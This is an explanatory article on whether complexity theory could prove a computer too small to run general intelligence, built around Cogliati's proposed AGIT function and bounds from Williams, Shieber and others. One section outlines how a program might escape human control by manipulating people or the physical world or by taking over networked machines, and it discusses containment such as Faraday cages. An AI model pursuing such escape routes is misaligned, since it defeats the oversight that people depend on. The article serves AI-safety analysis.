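# Provable compute limits for artificial general intelligence

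## What would it mean to prove that a computer is too small for general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the ability of a computer program to do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of thinking tasks that people can. A compute limit is a stated cap on a machine's speed, memory and running time. Proving a compute limit for AGI would mean proving that no program can achieve AGI on a machine within that limit. The question comes from AI safety, where some people want to know which computers are harmless. The tools for answering it come mostly from theoretical computer science, where researchers have studied since the 1960s how much time and memory a task requires.

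### The AGIT function

Josh Cogliati posed the question in this form in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about 2023. He starts from uranium. People can handle uranium safely because nuclear criticality safety, the study of how to keep a chain reaction from starting by accident, exists as a field. Computers have no equivalent. If they did, Cogliati suggests, the field might supply a function

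AGIT(architecture, time, flops, memory)

that takes a description of a computer and answers yes or no: could a machine with these resources "take off" into an AGI? His worry is an AI project that ends in a powerful AGI which is neither controllable nor ethical, though the function itself asks only about capability. "Architecture" covers the type of processor and whatever its makers have built into it. "Flops" is speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on ordinary decimal-type numbers that the machine does each second. Speed multiplied by running time gives the total amount of computation. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* uses a fuller version of that sum for AI training, which also counts the processors and the share of the time they are actually busy.

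Cogliati doubts that anyone could make AGIT total, meaning that it would return an answer for every possible machine. A partial function, which returns answers for only some machines, would still be useful. He offers guesses for two computers. For a top-ten supercomputer of 2023 running for a year, he thinks the answer is probably yes. For the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 KiB of memory and about 25,000 FLOP/s, he thinks the answer is very probably "False for all x", where x is the running time, meaning that no amount of time would be enough.

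Cogliati deliberately leaves the program out of the function's inputs and explains why with a science-fiction story. Astronomers spot an artificial object entering the solar system. A probe finds that an electromagnetic pulse and a burst of heat have ruined the object's electronics, but some etched glass has survived. The glass holds easily decoded instructions for building a series of machines, from a mechanical calculator to a supercomputer with 100 trillion FLOP/s and 16 terabytes of memory. It also includes programs, each with minimum processor and memory requirements, so people could instead run them on a computer of their own design that imitates the alien one. The damage suggests that someone did not want the package to arrive. Cogliati then asks, "How powerful of a computer are we willing to provide an unknown program?"

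Today's chat models take up gigabytes, but that doesn't show how much space a general intelligence needs, since the senders may be far better programmers than we are. Inspecting the programs may not help either. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), which considers a similar encounter, uses Löb's theorem, a result about what a proof system can establish about its own proofs, to argue that a checker with weaker powers of deduction than an alien AI could not prove the AI safe. A limit on the machine would avoid this problem, because it would hold even if no one understood the program.

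The limit has to apply to the whole machine, because even a short program might be able to do a lot on a large, fast computer. Cogliati guesses that 64 KiB would be more than enough for the code to train and run a transformer (the neural network design behind current chat models), together with a simple simulation of classical physics.

### One counterexample is enough

Written out, the claim that a machine M is too small says:

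> For every program p that fits on M, p is not a general intelligence.

AGIT should return "no" exactly when no program that fits on M is a general intelligence. A single counterexample would refute this claim, regardless of who wrote the program or whether anybody understands it. Showing that one program is not a general intelligence rules out only that program. Because M has finite memory, only finitely many programs fit on it, and checking all of them would prove the claim, but there are far too many to check one by one.

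Mathematicians were reminded of this in July 2026, when a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared. Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the conjecture in 1939, and mathematicians tried for 87 years to prove it. It concerns maps that move the points of a space by polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if such a map stretches every tiny region by the same nonzero factor, another polynomial map undoes it, so the map never sends two points to the same place. *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, posted the counterexample, which the AI model Claude Fable had found. It consists of three short formulas in x, y and z that send both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), which anyone can check by hand.

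The same caution applies to old computers. Cogliati observes that people have had machines as powerful as the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, for nearly half a century without producing an AGI on one. He concludes only that such machines are "reasonably safe", and he is right not to claim more, because people have tried only some of the programs that could run on them.

### Upper and lower bounds

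Roei Tell, in *Complexity Theory*, a 2026 lecture at the University of Toronto, defines a lower bound as a theorem that any computational process that solves a given problem must use at least a certain number of steps. A lower bound on memory likewise sets a minimum amount of memory. An upper bound shows that a certain number of steps or amount of memory is enough, usually by giving a method that needs no more than that.

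Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which makes n² small products. So n² is an upper bound on the work needed. At a Moscow seminar in 1960, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that it was also a lower bound, meaning that no method could do better. According to Scientific American, mathematicians had suspected this since antiquity. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, disproved the conjecture within a week by finding a faster method.

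Multiplying 23 × 45 shows how Karatsuba's trick works. The school method needs four products: 2×4, 2×5, 3×4 and 3×5. Karatsuba's needs only three: 2×4 = 8, 3×5 = 15 and (2+3)×(4+5) = 45. Subtracting the first two results from the third leaves 22, which is the sum of the two skipped products, 2×5 and 3×4. Eight hundreds, 22 tens and 15 units make 1,035. With longer numbers, the saving repeats each time one splits the numbers in half, so multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes about 59,000 small products instead of about a million. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover the Perfect Way to Multiply* describes a still faster method from 2019, some four thousand years after the Babylonians began multiplying.

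The upper bound kept falling because people kept finding better methods. Proving a lower bound means showing that something does not exist, as Tell tells his students, and this is possible for some tasks. One example is sorting four playing cards by comparing them two at a time. The cards can start in 24 orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so four comparisons can distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases. A method that always stops after four comparisons must therefore treat at least two starting orders alike and get one of them wrong, so at least five comparisons are necessary in the worst case. For n cards, the number is at least the base-2 logarithm of n!, the count of possible orders. The argument doesn't assume any particular sorting method, so it also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

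The bound applies only to methods that work by comparing cards. It doesn't apply to a person who reads the number on each card and puts the card straight into a numbered slot. A theorem about AGI would have to start from a description of computers broad enough to cover every real machine.

Given such a description, one could address AGI indirectly by picking a task that every general intelligence must be able to do, then proving that the task needs more resources than M has. Cogliati argues this way about the Commodore 64, using fluent language and simulation of the physical world as the tasks.

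### Making the claim exact

Proving the claim about M requires a precise meaning for each word in it, and even "fits on M" is hard to define. Memory is the number of bits a machine can store and change. The Commodore 64's 64 KiB come to 65,536 bytes, or 524,288 bits. A disk drive that the computer controls is in effect slower memory, and Cogliati counts it, along with the registers inside the processor. His follow-up, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?* (Cogliati, 2025), applies this count to a permitted home computer with 512 KiB of working memory and two 720 KiB floppy disks. The total is 1,952 KiB, a little under his ceiling of 2,048 KiB. In his view, a cassette recorder that works only when a human presses the button hardly matters. But if the processor has a language model built into its circuits, a machine with 64 KiB of ordinary memory could do far more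 than that figure suggests. Enough small machines on a network may also add up to a large one. His later post, *the fatal agi hardware gap*, describes the minimum hardware for AGI as a frontier that depends on memory, speed and input/output together.

Only limits on memory and time could rule out AGI on a general-purpose computer; the kind of computer could almost never do so. Apart from its finite memory, almost every such computer is a universal machine. Given enough memory and time, it can run any program that any other computer can, by imitating that computer step by step. A Commodore 64 with an endless supply of disks, and someone to swap them, could run a modern chat model, though extremely slowly.

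Kolmogorov complexity is one of two standard measures of how much a task or a piece of data demands. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run. A very short program can produce a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. This measure suits questions about memory because M would be too small if a general intelligence had to contain data whose complexity exceeded M's memory.

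The other measure uses Boolean circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Circuit Complexity* formally defines a circuit as a directed graph without loops, so signals only move forward. Unrolling a computer with fixed memory and a fixed running time gives such a network, with one layer of gates for each step. A proof that a task needs a very large circuit therefore also proves that small machines cannot finish it quickly.

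Mathematicians prove statements within a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the essential condition that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a given series of statements is a proof in the system. "Provable" is short for "provable from a given set of axioms", so a statement that one system leaves open may be a theorem of a stronger one.

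The last term is "general intelligence", which the start of this section defined as "roughly the full range of thinking tasks". That definition works in conversation but is too vague for a proof. Every theorem in this area replaces it with something exact, such as a score on a defined set of problems, so readers have to judge how much of the original idea the replacement captures.

### Existence, discovery and training

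People who say that a computer is too small for AGI may mean that no suitable program exists, that nobody will ever find one, or that nobody could train one on that computer. Only the first claim has the form set out above.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by Steve Byrnes, quotes two estimates from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Humans might at best manage it on a home computer from 1995, and could need a hundred or a thousand years to come close. If he is right, a suitable program for the 286 exists, but no human will ever write it. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either figure and doubts the one for the 286. Whatever the right figures are, whether a program exists is a separate question from whether humans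 can find it. The distinction becomes urgent in the alien story, where someone else has already done the search.

Developers create a modern AI model by training it, which means running a learning procedure over a great deal of data. This usually takes far more computation than running the finished model. In *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, Cogliati notes that almost any personal computer of the past decade with 4 GiB of memory can run a chat model that holds a decent conversation. The weaker of these computers could not have trained that model, and even the better ones would probably need about a decade to train a smaller one on carefully chosen data.

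It is unclear how much more computation it would take to train an AGI than to run it. Byrnes points out that raising a child into a competent engineer of twenty takes about twenty times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million for the ratio, apparently extrapolated from language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. In either case, a model trained in a data centre can be copied onto a much smaller machine.

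If no program that fits on M is a general intelligence, then nobody will find one and no training run confined to M will produce one. But a proof that training one is infeasible, on M or any other computer, would not show that M is too small. One group of researchers has announced a proof that creating AGI through learning is intractable, meaning that the required resources grow too fast to be supplied in practice. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof, but even a sound version would not settle whether a finished AGI program could fit on M.

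## What would count as a sufficient limit?

A compute limit is sufficient if no machine that stays within it can run a general intelligence. A theorem about a limit may fail to establish this because it covers fewer programs, or fewer machines, than its readers assume.

### A definition for a theorem

The choice of definition can settle the answer before any mathematics is done. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that existing AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using five kinds of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance and failed under three others. The result under an economic definition was inconclusive because there was not enough evidence that the systems could replace workers.

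An indirect proof that a machine M is too small for general intelligence needs a task that every general intelligence can do and M cannot. The proof still works if some unintelligent programs can do the task too, since it then shows that M cannot run them either. But if some general intelligence cannot do the task, the proof does not rule out that intelligence, which might fit on M.

A program passes the Turing test if human judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter review objections to the test in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle object that an enormous table of prepared answers could pass without any intelligence, which is no problem for a compute limit. The other common objection, which is more serious here, is that a very intelligent program might fail because it would have to imitate human typing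 errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. Judges are also unreliable. They once decided that a real person was a machine because they thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

Definitions based on human abilities avoid the play-acting. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10%, and counts only a score of 100% as AGI. It gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. But one of the ten abilities is speed, which includes reaction time, so a machine could miss 100% just by being slow. It might be easy to prove that a machine falls short in this way, but the same machine might still reason, plan and learn. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" sets several thresholds. According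 to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), its "Competent" level requires matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and the levels above it require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally outperforming everyone. A theorem ruling out the lowest of these levels would exclude the most programs.

None of these definitions is exact enough for a proof as it stands. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and keeping the questions private so that no system can have seen them. That is good practice for a test, but a mathematician cannot prove anything about unspecified questions. If the questions were a fixed, published list, a program could simply store the answers. The answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions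 with four options each take up 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, which a Commodore 64 could easily store. The mathematical equivalent of a private test is a rule for drawing tasks at random from a very large collection after the program is fixed.

Legg and Hutter's own definition is exact. They describe intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins it is best always to guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Their formula adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

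Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess.

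Nobody can compute this score exactly, because nobody can compute K in general. A theorem might still be possible, since mathematicians can prove bounds on quantities they cannot compute. Choosing a pass mark is harder. Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might do as well as one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A small program that excels in very simple environments might therefore outscore a person.

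The formula also depends on a "reference machine", in effect the programming language used to measure the shortest program. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice can overturn the ranking. For any behaviour a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine puts most of the weight on one environment, where any departure from the chosen behaviour means zero reward for ever. A theorem would therefore have to specify the reference machine first. Leike and Hutter also show that, although the best possible agent is not computable, a finite table of its first moves can score arbitrarily close to it, because rewards in the distant future count for very little. So for any pass mark below the maximum, some finite machine is enough, and it makes sense to ask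 how small that machine can be.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until one specifies a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a scoring method, and a budget for computation, memory, practice, time and outside tools. Majumdar rejects three short definitions. "Human-level" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or which tools. "Can solve any problem" is impossible because no algorithm solves every problem, and a narrower version depends on which problems are included. "Can learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible task.

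The central proof concerns an agent that is good at one task and bad at another. The agent counts as AGI if only the first task ever comes up and doesn't if only the second does, so its status depends on the mix of tasks. This shows that the mix must be stated, but not that every mix is equally reasonable. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can take away an agent's AGI status, but the proof doesn't show this. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, the proof works only by moving more than 5% of the weight onto a task that the agent fails.

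Majumdar's scheme gives a compute limit the form it needs, with M's resources as the budget. But the full definition also requires an AGI to obey constraints such as safety rules. A brilliant program that ignored the rules would not count, so a theorem built on this definition would not cover the programs that worry Cogliati. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has a similar problem. It uses an agent's worst score in each family of tests, which is convenient because one proven failure is enough to disqualify the agent. But its "AGI" level also requires sustained self-improvement, which a general intelligence might not have.

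The best candidate for a theorem is therefore a broad, named collection of tasks with a stated probability for each, a modest pass mark and no further requirements. The test should measure only what a system can do, not how it does it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "Levels of AGI" takes the same approach.

### Where the machine ends

M has to include everything that can help the program, including disks and tapes. Cogliati considers write-once media, such as paper tape and CD-R discs, safer than rewritable media of the same size. This makes sense for working memory, because the program cannot reuse the space, but a disc can also supply knowledge. In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Cogliati writes that he would gladly trade his own computer for one with 512 KB of memory and a CD-R drive if that removed the danger. A CD holds about 700 megabytes, more than a thousand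 times as much as that memory. It could contain a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and the computer could run the model very slowly by reading in a few weights at a time. A theorem therefore needs separate limits on how much data M can read and how much it can change.

If a model is built into the processor, a program one instruction long can call it, which creates the same loophole as Leike and Hutter's reference machines. One remedy is to write an emulator, a program that imitates M on an agreed, simple processor, and add the emulator's length to M's memory. A chip with a language model inside would need a huge emulator, so it would no longer count as small. Leike and Hutter considered a similar remedy and objected that it only replaces the choice of reference machine with the choice of agreed machine. Their objection matters less for a limit on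 real computers, since people could agree on an ordinary processor.

A network connection can undo any limit. A Commodore 64 with a modem could display answers from a data centre, and a user might not be able to tell that they were computed elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, although they admit this is like concluding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. A compute limit should count the whole system, so if the data centre computes the answers, it is part of M. If M excludes the data centre, the theorem must cap the number of bits that enter from outside or assume that there is no connection. Cogliati says a program might find a way to use a computer's circuits as a radio, so he would consider putting even a Commodore 64 in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

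The theorem has to rule out human help, which is the easiest kind to overlook, by restricting people to setting the tasks and reading the results. If an operator may also answer the program's questions or correct its mistakes, M contains a general intelligence from the start, because the operator is one, and no limit on the hardware could be sufficient.

### Running and learning

Even for an isolated machine, a limit based on what training needs could be too high to stop the machine from running a finished model. Cogliati considers LaMDA, a Google chat model with 137 billion weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up 548 gigabytes, so holding them would take 23 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes apiece, and training the model would take more. At one byte per weight, six cards would be enough to hold them.

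Majumdar's budget includes the practice an agent had before the test. A sufficient limit has to exclude that practice and all the other computation that went into finding the finished program.

Running a general intelligence still includes some learning, because a general intelligence can do, "or learn to do", what people can. Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term storage of new information among their ten abilities, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further, as Aguilera Briones explains, and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By that definition, a program could start on M with very little knowledge and still be intelligent. Everything it learned would also have to fit on M, so a claim about all programs would cover it, provided that the test allows enough time for learning. If the test lasts a day, every program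 on M might fail even though one of them would pass after a year of learning.

### Intelligence and escape

Cogliati's argument about the Commodore 64 is mainly about escape from human control. He says a program could escape by manipulating people, manipulating its physical surroundings, or taking over other computers. Manipulating people probably takes fluent language, and manipulating the surroundings takes some ability to simulate them, so he proposes to prove that a machine is safe by proving that it can neither use language fluently nor simulate its surroundings. He thinks a fluent vocabulary would not fit in the Commodore 64's 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) of memory. For simulation, he calculates the memory needed for a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules. If each of the 1,000 molecules needs nine four-byte numbers, and the program stores both a beginning and an end state, the total is 72,000 bytes,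 which is more than the machine has.

The calculation is fragile because a program that overwrote the old state as it ran would need only about half the space, and pushing a glass off a table doesn't require simulating molecules. The argument also leaves out the third way of escaping. Computer viruses have been taking over machines for decades without fluent language or a model of physics, so Cogliati's conclusion covers only Commodore 64s that are not on a network.

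"Cannot escape" and "cannot be generally intelligent" are different claims. A virus can spread without being generally intelligent, and a general intelligence might be unable to leave a sealed room. Whether a program can escape also depends on how it is monitored and what it is connected to, so a theorem about M alone could not prove that it can't. A proof that M cannot handle fluent language would support both claims, since people can speak fluently. But a proof that M cannot track a thousand molecules would not count against general intelligence, because people cannot do that in their heads either.

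### From the Commodore 64 to the supercomputer

Cogliati ranked five computers in about 2023:

| Computer | Memory | Speed (FLOP/s) | Speed relative to Commodore 64 | Cogliati's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25 thousand | 1 | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1 | 8 MiB | 160 million | 6,400 | Probably safe from accidental AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | 540,000 | Unknown |
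| IBM Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | 3.2 billion | Probably dangerous |
| Top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 TiB | 60 quadrillion | 2.4 trillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

The verdicts rest on different kinds of evidence. For the Cray-1, Cogliati cites its long record without an AGI and a comparison with the fruit fly, whose brain has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. He considers that brain roughly comparable to a Cray-1, and evolution has not made it generally intelligent. The comparison is weak evidence because evolution selected flies for survival and reproduction, not general reasoning. The Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, can run some language models, and about 6,000 of them would match Watson's speed. For the supercomputer, he relies on an estimate that imitating a human brain would take 20 quadrillion FLOP/s, a third of the machine's speed.

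The supercomputer is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the Commodore 64 (60 quadrillion divided by 25,000) and has about 17 billion times as much memory. Cogliati calls the factor of 2.4 trillion a safety margin for a world that used only isolated Commodore 64s. The margin would be that large only if general intelligence needed the whole supercomputer. If a Raspberry Pi is enough, the speed margin is a factor of 540,000, and people could reduce it by linking permitted machines together.

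Cogliati suggests narrowing the gap by finding the smallest computers that can play chess or Go at expert level. Such experiments can lower the upper bound for those games but cannot establish a lower bound.

AGIT could leave the middle of this table blank and still be useful. A machine given more memory or speed can still run everything it ran before. One proven "no" therefore covers every machine of the same type with no more memory and no more speed, and one proven "yes" covers every machine with at least as much of both. People who wanted to run the alien programs would need only one machine that had a proven "no" and was big enough to be worth using. They could treat "unknown" as "yes", so the function may return "unknown" often, but it must never return a false "no".

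No computer in the table is provably safe, since "almost certainly safe" is Cogliati's judgement and not a theorem. On a provably safe computer, no program could be dangerous, even one written by aliens. Cogliati calls a computer "probably safe" if people experimenting without a full understanding of AI are unlikely to create an AGI on it by accident. That depends on which programs people are likely to write, which changes as they learn, so a Cray-1 could become less safe in this sense without any change to its hardware. Cogliati gives progress in AI knowledge as one reason why the powerful computers of the past decade had not yet produced an AGI.

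## Which resource has to be limited: memory, speed or time?

Speed and running time mostly matter through their product, the number of steps a machine takes. Given the same memory, a slow machine can do in a year whatever a machine a thousand times faster does in about nine hours. The remaining choice is between limiting memory and limiting steps, and programmers often trade one for the other. A route planner can store the distance between every pair of towns, or work out each distance when someone asks. General intelligence may allow the same tradeoff, so a cap on memory that stops one program may not stop another that takes more steps.

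### A table of every conversation

The extreme case of storage is the table of prepared answers that Ned Block described in 1981. It holds a reply for every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour, perhaps modelled on what his fictional Aunt Bertha would say. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, works out the details, arranging the table as a tree. At each of the judge's turns, the tree has a branch for every message the judge could type, up to perhaps 500 characters, and each branch leads to one reply. The table also stores the timing of every character, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The scheme needs a fixed time limit, and the judges must not discuss their conversations with each other, because they might notice repeated replies.

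The machine does almost no calculation, since it only has to match what the judge types to a branch and print the reply. But the table is enormous. Even if the judge could choose from only 1,000 messages at each turn, there would be 10^30 branches after ten turns.

Block thought that a machine that looks up its replies in a table "has the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott argues that if an automatic procedure made the table by working out all of an intelligent program's replies in advance, we would have as much reason to call the table intelligent as the program. Whoever is right, this procedure matters for a compute limit because it replaces computing steps with storage. A cap on the number of steps per reply would therefore not be enough on its own, at least in theory.

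### A search through every program

At the other extreme, a very short program can make up for its lack of built-in knowledge by trying everything. Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs until one of them solves the problem. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* explains that a program l bits long gets a fraction 2^−l of the running time. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth, so the search takes about a million times as long as that program would take alone, plus the time for checking. The method suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, calls it nice in theory but unusable in this form because the slowdown is so large.

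A conversation or a game has no answer that a program can check. Hutter's AIXItl, a theoretical agent, therefore has each candidate program estimate the reward it will earn. Before it starts, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length P for those showing that a candidate never overestimates its reward. At every step after that, it runs all the approved candidates of up to l bits for up to t units of time each, then acts on the output with the highest estimate. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, each step takes time proportional to t·2^l, and the preparation takes time proportional to P²·2^P.

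AIXItl does at least as well, by Hutter's measure, as any program within those limits that has a short proof that its estimates are sound. This condition may exclude many programs, since even a very capable one might have no such proof. AIXItl is also far too slow to use. If it ran every candidate program of up to 1,000 bits (125 bytes) for one second each, a single action would take about 10^301 seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

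A cap on memory still limits exhaustive search, because the machine needs room for each candidate program and its data. But the search removes the need for anyone to find the right program beforehand and load it. A rule that let people load only short programs onto a large machine would therefore be insufficient without a cap on time.

### How long a memorising machine could last

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, proved a physical limit on how much conversation a table like Block's could hold. His proof starts from the problem that passing one Turing test is weak evidence of intelligence, since a table with very few entries could pass if the judge happened to ask questions it had entries for.

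In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) borrows a method from computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking random questions. Any one correct answer could be luck, but getting many right by luck quickly becomes very unlikely as the number of questions grows. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, red probably covers at least half of the board.

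Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations of a given length. The chance that it does well in more than three-quarters of 100 randomly chosen ones is less than 1 in 500, and for 1,000 conversations it is about 1 in 10^27. A machine that passes enough random tests can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all conversations of that length, including those no judge has tried. If it works by memory alone, it must have stored replies for every conversation it can handle.

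English carries about one bit of information per character, so each additional character from the judge roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. Shieber calculates an upper limit on storage by allowing one bit for every cube of space with sides of about 10^−35 metres, the Planck length, below which an attempt to store anything would create a black hole. That makes 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits. He rounds this up to 10^200, which is enough for about 670 characters, or 140 words. At 200 words a minute, the judge would exhaust the table in less than a minute. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the table would still last only about 800 words, or four minutes.

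Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe. If so, the whole table could fit inside something the size of a head. Shieber replies that the holographic principle, a result from the study of quantum gravity, limits the information in any region according to its surface area, however finely matter divides.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refines the calculation. Five bits per word at 200 words a minute comes to 16.7 bits per second, so the longest conversation a table can support is

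seconds = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7

For a table the size of the universe, this gives 36.6 seconds. But most of that table would be useless, because signals travel no faster than light and a reply stored a light-year away would take a year to arrive. Only storage within 36.6 light-seconds could matter in a conversation of that length. Putting this smaller radius into the formula gives 27.2 seconds, which allows a smaller radius still, and after a few repetitions the answer settles at 27.1 seconds. The size and age of the universe have dropped out of the calculation. Shieber repeats it for other stores:

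| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, ignoring signal delay | 36.6 seconds |
| As large as signal delay allows | 27.1 seconds |
| Size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| As large as signal delay allows, with the surface-area limit | 18.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The results barely change because doubling the storage adds only one bit, or 0.06 seconds, of conversation. Shieber's calculation overstates the number of Planck lengths in a metre by a factor of 2.6, but correcting this shortens the conversation by only a quarter of a second. The same formula gives 1.1 seconds of conversation, or about four words, for a Commodore 64 with 524,288 bits of memory, and 3.2 seconds for a supercomputer with 1,000 TiB.

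The proof relies on accepted physics and two measured quantities, the information content of English and the speed of speech. It holds for any hardware, including hardware not yet invented, and it would hold for aliens. But the judge must be free to ask anything, because a small table would be enough for a judge who kept to prepared topics.

Shieber's limit covers only programs that store a separate reply for every conversation. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while a program that adds needs only a few instructions. The proof doesn't apply to the adding program, or to a table in which two conversations share a branch because the same replies would suit both. Human brains can sustain hours of conversation, so far more compact methods certainly exist. The limit therefore rules out Block's machine as a threat, but it doesn't rule out any program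 that calculates its replies.

### How much memory does a long computation need?

A program that does calculate might seem to need a lot of memory for intermediate results if it runs for a long time. Complexity theorists usually study this on a multitape Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules and writes on several tapes. At each step it can change one square on each tape and move along by at most one square, so in t steps it can fill about t squares. In 1977 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that about t / log t squares are always enough for a computation of t steps, which is only a small saving. For decades researchers commonly believed that no method could do much better.

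Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that about √(t log t) bits of memory are enough for a computation of t steps. For a million steps, the older result gives 50,000 bits and the new one about 4,500, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms.

The method saves memory by recomputing intermediate results whenever it needs them. Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. During one block the machine can move at most b squares along each tape, so the block's outcome depends on a few short stretches of tape, as earlier blocks left them. Those blocks depend on earlier ones in turn, back to the start. These dependencies form a tree with the last block at the top and up to about t/b levels below it. The value at the top is the outcome of the whole computation.

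The obvious way to do this stores b bits at every level. With t/b levels, that adds up to t bits, so it saves nothing. In 2024, however, James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a much better way to evaluate trees of this kind. Their algorithm uses the same workspace of about b bits at every level. It adds new values on top of whatever the workspace already contains and subtracts them again later, so each level needs only about log b bits of its own. The total is about

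b + (t/b) × log b

The first term grows with block length and the second shrinks, so the best compromise is a block length of about √(t log t), which gives Williams's bound. Nobody knows in advance which earlier blocks each block depends on, because that is determined by how the machine moves along its tapes. So the simulation tries every possible pattern of movement, and a wrong guess produces an error message at the top of the tree.

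For 64 KiB, or 524,288 bits, setting √(t log t) equal to 524,288 gives a t of about 8.3 billion steps. A computation of that length could fill 8.3 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. Ignoring constant factors, 64 KiB is enough to reach the same answer, with about one sixteen-thousandth of the memory. Showing that some program fills a gigabyte as it runs therefore does not prove that M is too small, since another program may get the same result with far less memory.

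The simulation saves memory but takes far longer than the original computation, as the blog Computational Complexity (2025) points out. According to Williams, the Cook–Mertz method needs about 2^b steps to evaluate a block at a single point. When b is around 500,000, that number has more than 150,000 digits. Whether a faster simulation could save a similar amount of memory is an open question.

The saving also applies only to working memory. In this branch of theory, a machine can read its input any number of times, and the input does not count towards its memory. A chat model would still have to read its weights from somewhere, such as Cogliati's CD-R drive. If M includes all the storage a program can reach, Williams's theorem does not reduce the weights to 64 KiB.

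### Does the saving carry over to real computers?

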